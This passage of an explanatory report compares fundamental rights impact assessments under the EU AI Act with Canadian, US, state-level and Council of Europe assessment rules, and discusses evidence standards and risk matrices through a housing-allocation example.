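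The DPIA also has a stronger check before use. If the risk remains high despite the planned measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting the processing. According to Cyber Security 360, the controller can at this point redesign the processing, consult the authority or abandon the plan. The controller must also review the DPIA when the risk changes. The article says that a form filled in once and never updated is only a record of a past DPIA.

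But the DPIA is narrower in another respect. Cyber Security 360's companion article, *DPIA, LIA e FRIA*, points out that a FRIA does not require personal data to be involved. It covers everyone the system's use is likely to affect, including people the office has no records on. A family who never applied for a flat because they expected the software to reject them would belong in the FRIA, but the DPIA might easily omit them.

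The original Article 27 said that the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the article's obligations, but did not explain how. Since the 2026 amendment, the deployer may cross-reference the DPIA in the FRIA or copy in the relevant parts, and the template must provide for both where relevant. The housing office could describe its data once and focus the FRIA on affected groups and the consequences of a wrong ranking. Cyber Security 360 recommends something similar, because three departments may otherwise describe the same system in terms that do not match.

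Cross-references save work without removing any of the six elements. But the authority receives the filled-out template, and if an answer only refers to section 4 of the DPIA, the authority may have to request that document before it can judge the answer. Copying the relevant passage into the template would avoid this with little extra work.

The data protection impact assessment, where one is required, also relies on the provider's information, because Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to use what they receive under Article 13. An error in the instructions for use could therefore appear in both assessments, and their agreement would not then show that the information is correct.

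### When the duties begin

Deployers were originally due to start carrying out FRIAs on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed this by sixteen months. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk as regulated products. The regulation does not tie these dates to the publication of standards, so a further delay to prEN 18228 would not change them.

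According to Legal 500, the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. A bank that put a credit-scoring system into service in October 2027 could keep using it without a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as long as the design did not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design stays the same, and the 2024 text set a deadline of 2 August 2030. Suppliers therefore have some reason to release products before December 2027 and to avoid redesigning them afterwards, even where a redesign would make them safer.

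This timetable does not affect the GDPR. Until December 2027, the DPIA is the only one of these assessments that EU law requires the housing office to carry out.

### Is the FRIA too weak?

Critics object to the FRIA's scope and procedure. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer confederation CECU, describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed template. This description is fair, because Article 27 does not specify who in the organisation should carry out the assessment, what they should know about fundamental rights, or how they should support their answers.

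The penalty for a missing FRIA is also uncertain. In the 2024 text, fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover apply to breaches of listed articles, which include the deployer's general duties in Article 26 but not the FRIA duty in Article 27. The penalty therefore depends largely on the rules each member state has set.

The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, or ENNHRI (2025), made seven recommendations to the Commission before the template existed. It asked for public consultation on the template and guidance to accompany it, and the drafts of November 2026 partly meet both requests. It also recommended that assessors have expertise in fundamental rights or get help, and that methods and benchmarks be grounded in human rights standards. Further recommendations concerned transparency, effective remedies and consistency with other rules. Finally, it asked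 the Commission to stress that the main purpose of a FRIA is to prevent violations. This last recommendation relates to the weakness in element (f), which the Commission could partly repair by adding a question on prevention to the template.

Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that AI can affect more rights than the 23 that the Act identifies. They pay particular attention to vulnerability and to intersectionality, in which several characteristics combine to someone's disadvantage. For example, the housing software might treat women and migrants fairly on average and still rank migrant women too low. Article 27 refers to fundamental rights in general and to "groups", so a deployer can examine this, but is less likely to if the template has no question about it.

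Participation is optional. According to Recital 96, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", such as representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. However, recitals explain a law without creating duties, and Article 27 does not mention consultation. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* uses the recital as the starting point for a participatory FRIA that deployers could adopt voluntarily. The GDPR goes slightly further, requiring a controller to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". The housing office could complete its FRIA without speaking to any applicants, although they are the people most likely to know how the old system failed them.

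The main argument for a light procedure is that it costs less. The European Union justified the 2026 amendments on the grounds that delays to standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Most European companies are small or medium-sized, and having to hire rights experts and hold consultations would burden small deployers most. A long procedure could also produce long documents that nobody reads. The amending regulation's stated aim was to make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection".

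Sirpa Rautio, director of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025), accepted part of this argument. She welcomed simplification, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights, particularly in high-risk areas", and said that assessing these risks was also good for business. Her agency, which had interviewed providers and deployers before the amendment, also wanted oversight bodies to have enough money, staff and technical support. These resources matter more under a light procedure, because an authority with two people to read hundreds of completed templates will catch few mistakes.

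The simplification argument is convincing for cross-references, which save the deployer some copying without changing its duties. It is much less convincing for the delay, because an applicant whom the housing software wrongly rejects in the spring of 2027 has less protection than she would have had under the original timetable. Cost also does not explain why a large private employer should be exempt from the FRIA when a small town council is not.

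## What do other governments require?

Article 27 of the AI Act requires every deployer that must complete a FRIA to cover the same six elements. In Canada's federal government, officials instead answer a scored questionnaire about each system, and the score determines how much expert review and human involvement the system needs. US federal agencies apply a single threshold, and any system above it needs testing, an impact assessment and an independent review. The Canadian and US rules bind only government bodies, so a private landlord in either country could use the housing office's ranking software without being subject to them.

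### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has been in effect since April 2019. Before a federal department uses an automated decision system on real clients, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and publish the results.

The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgement in an administrative decision, meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers a system that produces summaries to help an officer judge eligibility, and a pilot whose outputs affect some clients. It does not cover a chatbot that only directs people to government websites. National security systems are also excluded, although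 the guide encourages departments to comply as far as they can.

The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, divided into six areas.

| Area | What officials answer questions about | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, disadvantaged groups among the clients, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
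| System | Capabilities, who developed it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, learns during use or uses protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision that the system makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, how long they last, whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, steps against bias | 16 | 55 |
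| Raw impact score | | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions concern mitigation and are worth up to 77 points. Up to 10 points are for consultation, and up to 67 are for measures such as data checks, audit trails, privacy protection and ways to challenge a decision.

Mitigation does not reduce the raw score point by point. If the mitigation score M reaches 80% of its maximum, which is 61.6 points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score R. Below that it deducts nothing:

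current score = R, if M < 61.6

current score = 0.85 × R, if M ≥ 61.6

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I ("little to no impact") runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

Suppose a federal department ranked housing applicants with software like the city's, and its answers, invented here, scored 12 points for project, 9 for system, 9 for algorithm, 8 for decision, 30 for impact and 24 for data. The raw score is 92, or 54.4% of the maximum, which is Level III. Scoring 60 points for mitigation would change nothing, but scoring 62 would reduce the current score to 78.2, or 46.3%, which is Level II. The difference matters to applicants because, under the directive's 2023 text, a human must make the final decision at Level III, while the software may decide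 alone at Level II.

The deduction changes the level only for systems that score slightly above a boundary. A raw score between 51% and about 59% can drop from Level III to Level II, and one between 76% and about 88% can drop from Level IV to Level III. Mitigation cannot lower the level of a system with a raw score above 88%.

The weights are also debatable. Data can contribute more points than impact. A system with all 52 impact points and none elsewhere would score 31%, which is only Level II. In practice, a system with such severe effects would also score points in other areas, but its level would depend on those points. A department that consulted nobody could still earn 67 of the 77 mitigation points, or 87%, and receive the full deduction.

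A more serious flaw is the instruction that officials select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But for risk questions it treats an unknown risk as the lowest risk, which most favours new kinds of systems that nobody yet understands well. In the housing example, unknown answers worth 8 points would reduce the raw score from 92 to 84 (49.7%), and the software would reach Level II without any extra safeguards.

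Canada has two checks against this. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that the answers match the system it built. At Level II and above, an expert also reviews the answers.

### What each Canadian level demands

The requirements below come from the directive's 2023 text, and the details of peer review come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

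| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
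| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | The department's deputy head | Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring among the improvements. In November 2024, its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* had proposed requiring notice at every level, approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II, and the ability for humans to override the system at every level. The override requirement would narrow the gap between the requirements at Levels II and III. The adopted wording may differ.

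Under the 2023 text, every department must set up processes before launch to test the data and the model for unintended biases and other causes of unfair outcomes, whatever the system's impact level. The 2024 proposal added tests for accuracy and infringements of human rights. Neither text sets a pass mark. A department can publish a complete AIA with no test report attached, because the AIA is a set of answers and the Government of Canada tells officials to be ready to supply documentary evidence on request.

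Canadian departments have better access to the evidence than a deployer has under the AI Act. When a department uses proprietary software, the Government of Canada must retain the right to access and test it if an audit, investigation or court case requires it, and may authorise outsiders to do so. That right would not cover an official who only wants to check the supplier's accuracy figure before launch, unless the contract went further.

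Peer review is the stage at which someone examines the evidence. Reviewers should have at least five years' relevant experience, or an equivalent combination of education and experience, and must disclose conflicts of interest, including payment for the review. They first check the AIA answers and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for an updated AIA, they should not continue until the department has addressed them. They then examine the data, the model, fairness, privacy, security and test results, "without necessarily replicating the outputs". The Government of Canada suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

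The department picks the reviewer, who has no veto, and the department may reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme considers the report and the department's response before launch. But the department must publish the report, or a plain-language summary if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure. If a department launched despite a major objection, the objection would normally be public, which is a stronger check than the FRIA's notification to an authority.

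Departments must review the AIA on a schedule they set, and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The Government of Canada is more specific than ISO/IEC about which changes count. A department must update the AIA if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, applies the system to a different population, or uses it for another service. It does not need to do so for routine maintenance, a security patch, or retraining that leaves the system's capabilities largely unchanged. The retraining exemption relies on the department noticing when retraining has changed the system more than intended.

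Departments that cannot meet a requirement may ask the government-wide Enterprise Architecture Review Board for an exception. They must give their reasons and first get approval from the assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer.

### The US rules for high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's policies for the internal operations of the federal government, issued memorandum M-25-21. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) records it as enacted on 3 April 2025. Friedler's *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls such memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they turn general principles into procedures that an agency can follow. Such memoranda are also easy to replace. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that M-25-21 merged the Biden administration's separate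 categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one category, "high-impact" AI.

A use of AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, according to the definition quoted in the National Law Review. This is narrower than Canada's test. If an officer weighs the housing ranking alongside an interview and a home visit, a Canadian department would still need an AIA, but an American agency could argue that the ranking is not a principal basis for the decision. The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* lists those in health care as diagnosis, treatment, medically relevant functions of devices, the allocation of care under public insurance, and the control of insurance costs.

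Each agency must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI, according to Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says*. Before deployment, the agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment. It must also keep monitoring the system with periodic human review, train the people who operate it, ensure human oversight, offer remedies or appeals to people affected by a decision, and seek feedback from users and the public.

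The testing must reflect expected real-world outcomes. A federal housing agency could not rely on the supplier's results for an average population if its applicants were mostly elderly or had irregular incomes. The agency must also prepare plans to reduce the risks it finds. These requirements are stronger than those of the FRIA, which a deployer can complete without running any test, but the memo sets no sample size or acceptable error rate.

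FairNow, a vendor of compliance software, and the National Law Review between them list the contents of the impact assessment:

- the intended purpose and expected benefit;
- the quality of the data and the performance of the model;
- the potential impacts of using the system;
- the schedule for reassessment;
- the costs;
- the independent review.

The six elements of the FRIA do not include costs and benefits. An assessment that includes them helps an agency decide whether to use the system at all. If the housing software saves two officers' salaries and wrongly rejects 300 families a year, a reader can see both figures in one document. But the savings may be easier to count than the harm, which could make the benefits look more certain than they are.

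The review must take place before risk acceptance, when a responsible official formally agrees to use the system despite the remaining risk. This order is sensible because a review after the decision would have little influence on it. After a freedom of information request, the ACLU (2025) published papers that may contain a draft of the memo. According to these papers, the agency's AI governance is responsible for setting up the review process, but the wording does not require the reviewer to come from outside the agency. Canada also allows reviewers from within the public service, but advises departments to choose someone from outside the department.

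Under the memo, an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system by determining in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. Agencies must track these waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly. The second ground is open to generous interpretation by an officer who is also expected to promote AI adoption. The White House (2025) describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates", whose tasks include promoting adoption as well as reducing the risks of higher-impact AI. In Canada, exceptions go to a board outside the department, and that board has less reason to want a particular project to succeed.

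Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document compliance, and they must stop or pause any high-impact use that does not comply. They must publish an inventory of their AI uses but need not publish the impact assessments. An applicant rejected through a federal agency's ranking system could therefore learn that the system exists, and whether the agency waived a safeguard, without being able to read what the agency thought might go wrong.

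### Colorado, California, South Korea and the Council of Europe

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, adopted in 2024, extended impact assessment to private companies that use AI in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. FairNow observes that the federal high-impact categories largely match the uses that Colorado treats as high-risk. Under the 2024 text, the deployer's assessment covers the system's purpose, benefits and context; its input data and outputs; its performance metrics and known limitations; transparency; and monitoring after deployment. The analysis of harm covers only algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact between protected groups. It would therefore miss most of the harm done by software that wrongly rejected families at random.

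In 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its AI act from February to 30 June 2026, partly to leave time for further changes. A company should therefore check the law's current status and text before relying on the 2024 list.

California's privacy regulator issued rules that took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, which would include a large private landlord but not a public housing office. A business must assess the risks before it uses automated technology to make a significant decision about someone's housing, job, education, credit or health care. If the use began before 2026 and continues, the business has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. It must record why it processes the data, which data it uses, how the technology reaches its output, the benefits, the harms to privacy and the safeguards. It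 must also record whether it will go ahead, and someone with the authority to make that decision must approve the assessment. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits, a comparison that the FRIA does not include.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes binding duties on businesses that provide high-impact AI, including risk management, human oversight and documentation. The impact assessment provision is weaker, since these businesses need only make efforts to assess effects on fundamental rights in advance. Public bodies must give priority to products whose providers have done an assessment. This could influence a supplier that sells to ministries, but it gives little incentive to one that sells only to private employers.

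The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the method in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. An assessor first analyses the context to find out where the risks lie and whether a full assessment is worthwhile. The assessor then works with affected people, rates each possible harm and plans the response. The ratings depend on how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed and how likely it is. For example, a family that loses a flat because of a wrong ranking may wait years for another, so an assessor would rate that loss as more severe than a week's delay, even if both were equally likely.

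HUDERIA has a separate step for engaging with affected people, and none of the binding rules gives engagement as large a role. Canada gives departments credit for consultation but doesn't require them to consult the public. California requires businesses to involve employees who take part in the processing, but consulting consumers is optional. The US memo requires feedback from users and the public, though agencies have considerable freedom in how they collect it.

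| Rules | Who assesses | Test results required? | Affected people consulted? | Who reviews | What is published | What forces an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, AIA | Federal department | Testing required, but no results in the questionnaire | Optional; consultation earns points | One or more experts from Level II | The AIA, and the peer review or a summary | A schedule set by the department; a change in functionality or scope |
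| US, M-25-21 | Federal agency | Yes, before deployment | Yes, through feedback from users and the public | An independent reviewer, possibly from the same agency | An inventory of uses, and waivers | The agency's reassessment schedule |
| Colorado, 2024 text | Deployer or its contractor | Performance metrics and known limitations | No | Attorney general, on request | A summary of high-risk systems in use and how the deployer manages discrimination risks | One year; 90 days after a substantial modification |
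| California | Business | Not expressly | Optional | A manager approves; the state can demand the report | Nothing; the regulator receives summary information | Three years; 45 days after a material change |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Provider, as a duty to make efforts | Not in the Act | Not in the Act | Nobody by default | Nothing by default | Nothing in the Act |
| HUDERIA | Any body that adopts it | No fixed test | Yes, as a separate step | The adopting body decides | The adopting body decides | Regular review; changes in the system or its context |
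| EU, FRIA | Certain deployers | No | Optional | An authority receives it, without having to approve it | A summary, for public authorities | The deployer considers that an element has changed |

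## What evidence should support an assessment's claims?

Most of these rules list the topics an assessment must cover but don't specify how strong the evidence must be, so officials have to guess when they have done enough. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes fifteen pilots in which Dutch government organisations used the FRAIA, a questionnaire about an algorithm's effects on fundamental rights. The organisations did not always know when an answer was sufficient, and there was concern that people would treat the questionnaire as a set of boxes to tick.

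Which evidence is sufficient depends on the claim. The housing office would make at least four claims in its assessment: that the software works for ranking applicants, that it affects certain people, that a given harm is unlikely or mild, and that a safeguard works. Evidence for one may be useless for another.

### Evidence that the system works

The best evidence before launch is a test on cases like those the system will handle, with separate results for each group. Suppose a housing office tests its software on 1,000 past applications from families who were entitled to a flat, and the software wrongly rejects 16 of them, or 1.6%. Those 16 include 10 of the 950 smaller families (about 1%) and 6 of the 50 large families (12%). The overall error rate is low, but a large family is about eleven times as likely as a smaller one to be wrongly rejected.

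Error rates for small groups are also very uncertain. With 6 errors in 50 cases, the true rate for large families could be anywhere between 5% and 24%. Even if a test of *n* cases produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the software wrongly rejects at most 1 in 200 large families, the office would need about 600 such cases with no errors. A small town does not have that many, so it would have to pool its data with other towns or admit that it does not know the rate.

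A supplier's benchmark is weaker evidence, because the supplier may have tested an older version, or used applicants with steadier incomes than the town's. The office's own test can also mislead if it treats its officers' past decisions as correct, because it then measures agreement with the officers, including any prejudice they had. A better check is to have a second officer decide a sample of cases from the original documents, without seeing the ranking or the first decision.

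The equipment around a system can also affect how well it works. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI tool that detects cancer poorly because the scanner supplies low-quality images. A test on high-quality images would miss this problem. An agent depends on other software even more than this tool depends on its scanner.

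### Evidence about who is affected

The office can count its applicants by age, income and family size, but its records omit people who gave up or never applied. Consultation can reach some of them, and can also uncover harms that a test would miss. For example, a mother who works irregular shifts might explain that the online form requires a single monthly income, so she entered her best month. An accuracy test would not reveal this, because the test data contain the same misleading figure.

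Consultation is good for finding kinds of harm but poor for showing how common they are, because people with free time and organised groups are more likely to turn up and the office usually chooses whom to invite. Applicants also have little influence if they are consulted after the office has signed the contract. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, states that an assessment must inform the decision to deploy, not merely justify it afterwards.

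In the version of the FRAIA set out in the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), citizen panels and interest groups take part in only one of four stages, while the legal adviser and project leader take part in all of them. Wider participation can bring disagreement. *Proposing PaFRIA* refined its participatory method with deployers, affected end-users and experts, and identified six clusters of tensions while doing so.

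A note that "stakeholders were consulted" is therefore poor evidence. CECU wants the record to include discussions and decisions so outsiders can review them. In the housing case, a useful record would list which groups the office met, what they objected to, and what the office changed or refused to change.

### Evidence that a harm is unlikely or mild

To estimate how often a harm occurs, the office can use incident records, including its own complaints and reports from other cities that use the same software. But these records include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and a rejected family can rarely tell that the ranking was wrong. A year without complaints may mean that there were no errors or that nobody found them. Rechecking a random sample of rejections would help the office tell which.

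A pilot can show how staff really use the software, such as whether they read the file or only glance at the rank. But pilots are short, and the staff who volunteer for them may be unusually careful. Rare harms will probably not appear. If a harm affects 1 applicant in 2,000, a pilot with 300 applicants has only about a 14% chance of including a case. The pilot can also hurt people. The office can avoid most of this danger by recording the rankings without showing them to the officers who make the decisions, but then it learns nothing about how the rankings influence those officers.

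To show that a harm is mild, the office needs to know what happened to the people affected. Appeal records could show how long wrongly rejected families waited for another flat, and social workers might know where they lived in the meantime. A low error rate doesn't show that the harm is mild, because even a rare mistake can leave someone homeless.

### Evidence that a safeguard works

Suppose the office relies on senior officers to review every rejection. A written policy and training certificates show that this safeguard exists, but not that it catches errors. To find out whether it does, the office has to test the reviewers. It could mix 40 applications it knows were wrongly rejected into the ordinary pile and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 22, or 55%, they would miss about 7 of the 16 wrongful rejections in the earlier test at that rate.

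Such a trial should use normal workloads and deadlines. Reviewers who know about it may take more care than usual, and planted errors may be more obvious than real ones. It would also help to have some reviewers judge the files without seeing the ranking. If they catch more errors than reviewers who see it, the ranking is probably influencing the people who are supposed to check it.

Several safeguards together may protect people less than their separate results suggest. If review misses 45% of errors and appeals miss 50%, the share that gets past both is 22.5% only if the two fail independently. An appeals officer who reads the same misleading income figure as the reviewer will tend to make the same mistake.

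### Rating the harm to each right

Once the office has this evidence, it has to decide how serious each risk is. Mantelero wrote his expert note of May 2026 to help applicants for EU research funding and their ethics reviewers do this. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the note has assessors rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, without numeric scores. The rating depends on how likely the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to put right.

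The Catalan model, developed under Mantelero and the Catalan data protection authority, includes the same four factors. Mantelero and colleagues define the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Probability of harm | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to overcome the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely or very unlikely | Few of the people identified as potentially affected | Minor | No real difficulty, such as time spent correcting data |
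| Medium | May occur | Some of them | Significant | Some difficulty, such as extra costs or stress |
| High | Likely | Most of them | Serious | Serious difficulty, such as financial loss or worsening health |
| Very high | Very likely | Almost all of them | Serious or even irreversible | Impossible to overcome, such as lasting illness or death |

The assessor uses a four-by-four matrix to combine probability and exposure into the likelihood of harm to one right, and combines gravity and effort into severity in the same way. For example, medium probability and medium exposure give medium likelihood, while high gravity and high effort give high severity. A final matrix combines likelihood and severity into the overall impact on that right. After choosing safeguards, the assessor repeats the rating to show the residual risk.

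In an interview with APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, Mantelero said he chose a four-level scale because people tend to put everything in the middle of a scale with three or five levels. Mantelero and colleagues want assessors to estimate likelihood from earlier cases, comparable situations and simulations, and severity mainly from legal analysis and court decisions. But the tables in their template have no column for this evidence, so an office could add human review and lower a rating from high to low without recording any test of the reviewers.

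Descriptive levels can also conceal large differences, since "may occur" could describe a harm that strikes 1 person in 50 or 1 in 5. Talbot (2018) summarises the risk analyst Tony Cox's argument that risk matrices can give identical ratings to very different risks and sometimes rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, find that organisations already rely heavily on subjective scores for likelihood and impact. Writing the measured frequency beside the label would reduce this problem, and Mantelero's objection to scores is not a reason to leave that frequency out.

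Exposure is also hard to rate because it depends on whom the assessor counts. Large families make up 5% of the applicants in the housing test, so a harm confined to them would have low exposure. If the assessor counts only large families, the same harm could have high exposure. The assessment should therefore state which population each rating covers.

### Why averaging hides harm

Suppose the housing office gives its software a low rating for data protection, freedom of expression and the right to an effective remedy, but a very high one for the right to housing assistance. If it converted the levels to numbers from 1 to 4, the average would be:

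(1 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 1.75

This rounds to 2, or "medium", although some families could lose their homes. If the office then examined two more rights and rated both low, the average would fall to 1.5, so a more thorough assessment would make the software look safer even though nothing had changed for these families.

Mantelero and colleagues reject such averages because the law considers each right independently, so a small effect on data protection cannot compensate for a large effect on free expression. Engineers have a similar rule for different kinds of loss. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says a single matrix can cover injuries, environmental damage and financial loss if people can express them in common terms, such as money. There is no accepted way to do this for the loss of a family's home and the loss of its privacy. Canada's questionnaire has much the same weakness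 because it adds up points from six areas.

Rights can still conflict, and Mantelero and colleagues allow a balancing test after the assessor has rated each right. In one of their cases, a platform that analysed students' learning, they accepted some effect on privacy because of the benefit to education. Readers can dispute that trade-off because the assessment explains it, whereas averaging the ratings would hide it.

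MediaLaws (2025) describes a method that combines a questionnaire with a numeric score for each right, based on severity and probability. Keeping these scores separate avoids the averaging problem unless somebody adds them together. Shapiro, in *quantitative privacy risk analysis*, considers most numerical models of privacy risk largely arbitrary, but argues that a model adapted from information security could give more meaningful measurements and help organisations compare safeguards. This seems right for harms that the office can count, but for a loss of dignity, a score of 3.2 would look more precise than "high" without adding any information.

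### The Catalan template and the 2026 note

The Catalan template and the May 2026 note share a method but have different users. The Catalan authority designed its template for organisations that develop or use AI. The template opens with a questionnaire on the system, the people it may affect, the relevant rights and court decisions, the existing controls, and how stakeholders are involved. The matrices follow, then tables for the risk before and after safeguards. The note includes a checklist for ethics reviewers, who should request an assessment if a research proposal lacks one. According to Rijo, it also has examples drawn from 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, though it does not mention the 2026 changes to the AI Act.

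Mantelero and colleagues tried the Catalan template on real projects in education, staff management, health care and social services. They found that people with suitable experience could complete a first round in two or three three-hour meetings, and concluded that a FRIA need not be an excessive burden. Six to nine hours may be enough to rate harms from existing evidence, but that is too little time to test the software, try out the reviewers and interview applicants. The trials are therefore evidence that the template is usable, but much weaker evidence that the ratings were correct. Checking the ratings would require comparing them with what later happened to people. APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) nonetheless lists the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities among the template's adopters.

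The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from the Catalan network of data protection officers, DPD en xarxa, combines both assessments in one form, so an organisation describes its project only once. The form has a section for the opinions of the people whose data are involved, and an early question about less intrusive ways to get the same result. The data protection part takes up about 40 of its 64 pages and the fundamental rights part only five, though the rights questionnaire may need long answers. In his note, Mantelero criticises DPIAs in which data protection categories obscure the effects on other rights, and an office that has just filled in 40 pages on data may well repeat that mistake.

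### Connecting the evidence to the claim

Even when evidence is good, readers may not know what it proves. Engineers who work on aircraft, railways and nuclear plants often address this by writing an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a certain property in a particular setting. If the claim concerns safety, it is called a safety case. The writer divides the main claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions that connect them.

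The housing office might claim that its whole process will wrongly reject at most 1 in 200 eligible families, whatever their size. The argument could have three parts:

- the software alone wrongly rejects at most 1 in 100 families of each size, according to a test on past applications;
- the reviewers catch at least half of these errors, according to a trial with planted mistakes;
- next year's applicants will resemble past ones, according to a comparison of their incomes and family sizes.

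Half of 1 in 100 is 1 in 200, so the conclusion follows if all three parts are true. But the test above found a 12% error rate for large families, which contradicts the first part. The trial is also too small to establish that reviewers catch at least half of the errors. They caught 22 out of 40, so their true success rate could be as low as 40%. An ordinary report might put these results in different chapters, and a busy manager could approve the software without connecting them.

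The main objection to assurance cases is that they invite advocacy. The author starts from the conclusion that the system is acceptable and then looks for support, as a lawyer would for a client. A diagram of claims and evidence can then make an assumption of safety look like a finding. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

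One remedy is to require the author to include the best evidence against each claim. Another is independent review, preferably by someone who can rerun tests and request missing data, because a reviewer who sees only the finished document can check its logic but may not notice what the author left out. Payment also matters, because a consultant who hopes for more work from the office has a reason to be lenient. Straatman and colleagues recommend that a supervisor with no stake in the substance guide the discussion during the assessment. This comes earlier than Canada's peer review and could stop a team from settling on its conclusion too soon, but the supervisor does not necessarily check the data.

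### Where nobody can measure

Some effects cannot be measured in advance, such as the harm a year in a hostel will do to a particular child, or the number of people who will lose trust in the city because software ranked them. The office can include these effects only by relying on expert judgement. If it left them out, its assessment would give too much weight to harms that happen to produce data. Mantelero told the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) that the result of a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) will always depend on the skill and judgement of the expert who applies the model.

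Judgement is more convincing when the experts show how they reached it. Several people could rate a harm separately before discussing it, and record their reasons, any comparable cases or court decisions, and what would change their minds. Mantelero and colleagues recommend a team that combines knowledge of fundamental rights, AI design and the local social setting. Mantelero says very few such experts exist at present, although he found that data protection officers could do the work with the right training. FRA also found that many people working with high-risk systems do not know how to assess these risks systematically.

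The scarcity of experts is a reason to save their judgement for questions that need it. An experienced lawyer may be the best person to judge how serious it is for a family to lose a flat. But the lawyer's opinion that the reviewers will catch most mistakes is weaker evidence than the results of a trial in which they check 40 files containing planted mistakes.

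## What do completed assessments contain?

An impact assessment can fail because nobody writes it, because its claims lack evidence, or because it has no effect on the system. Each failure needs a different remedy. A law can compel an office to write a missing assessment, but it may do little about an office that ignores its findings. Outsiders find it hard to tell which failure has occurred because most organisations don't publish their assessments. The available evidence comes mainly from interviews, the assessments that Canada publishes and, for agents, a survey of what developers disclose.

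### How many organisations assess at all?

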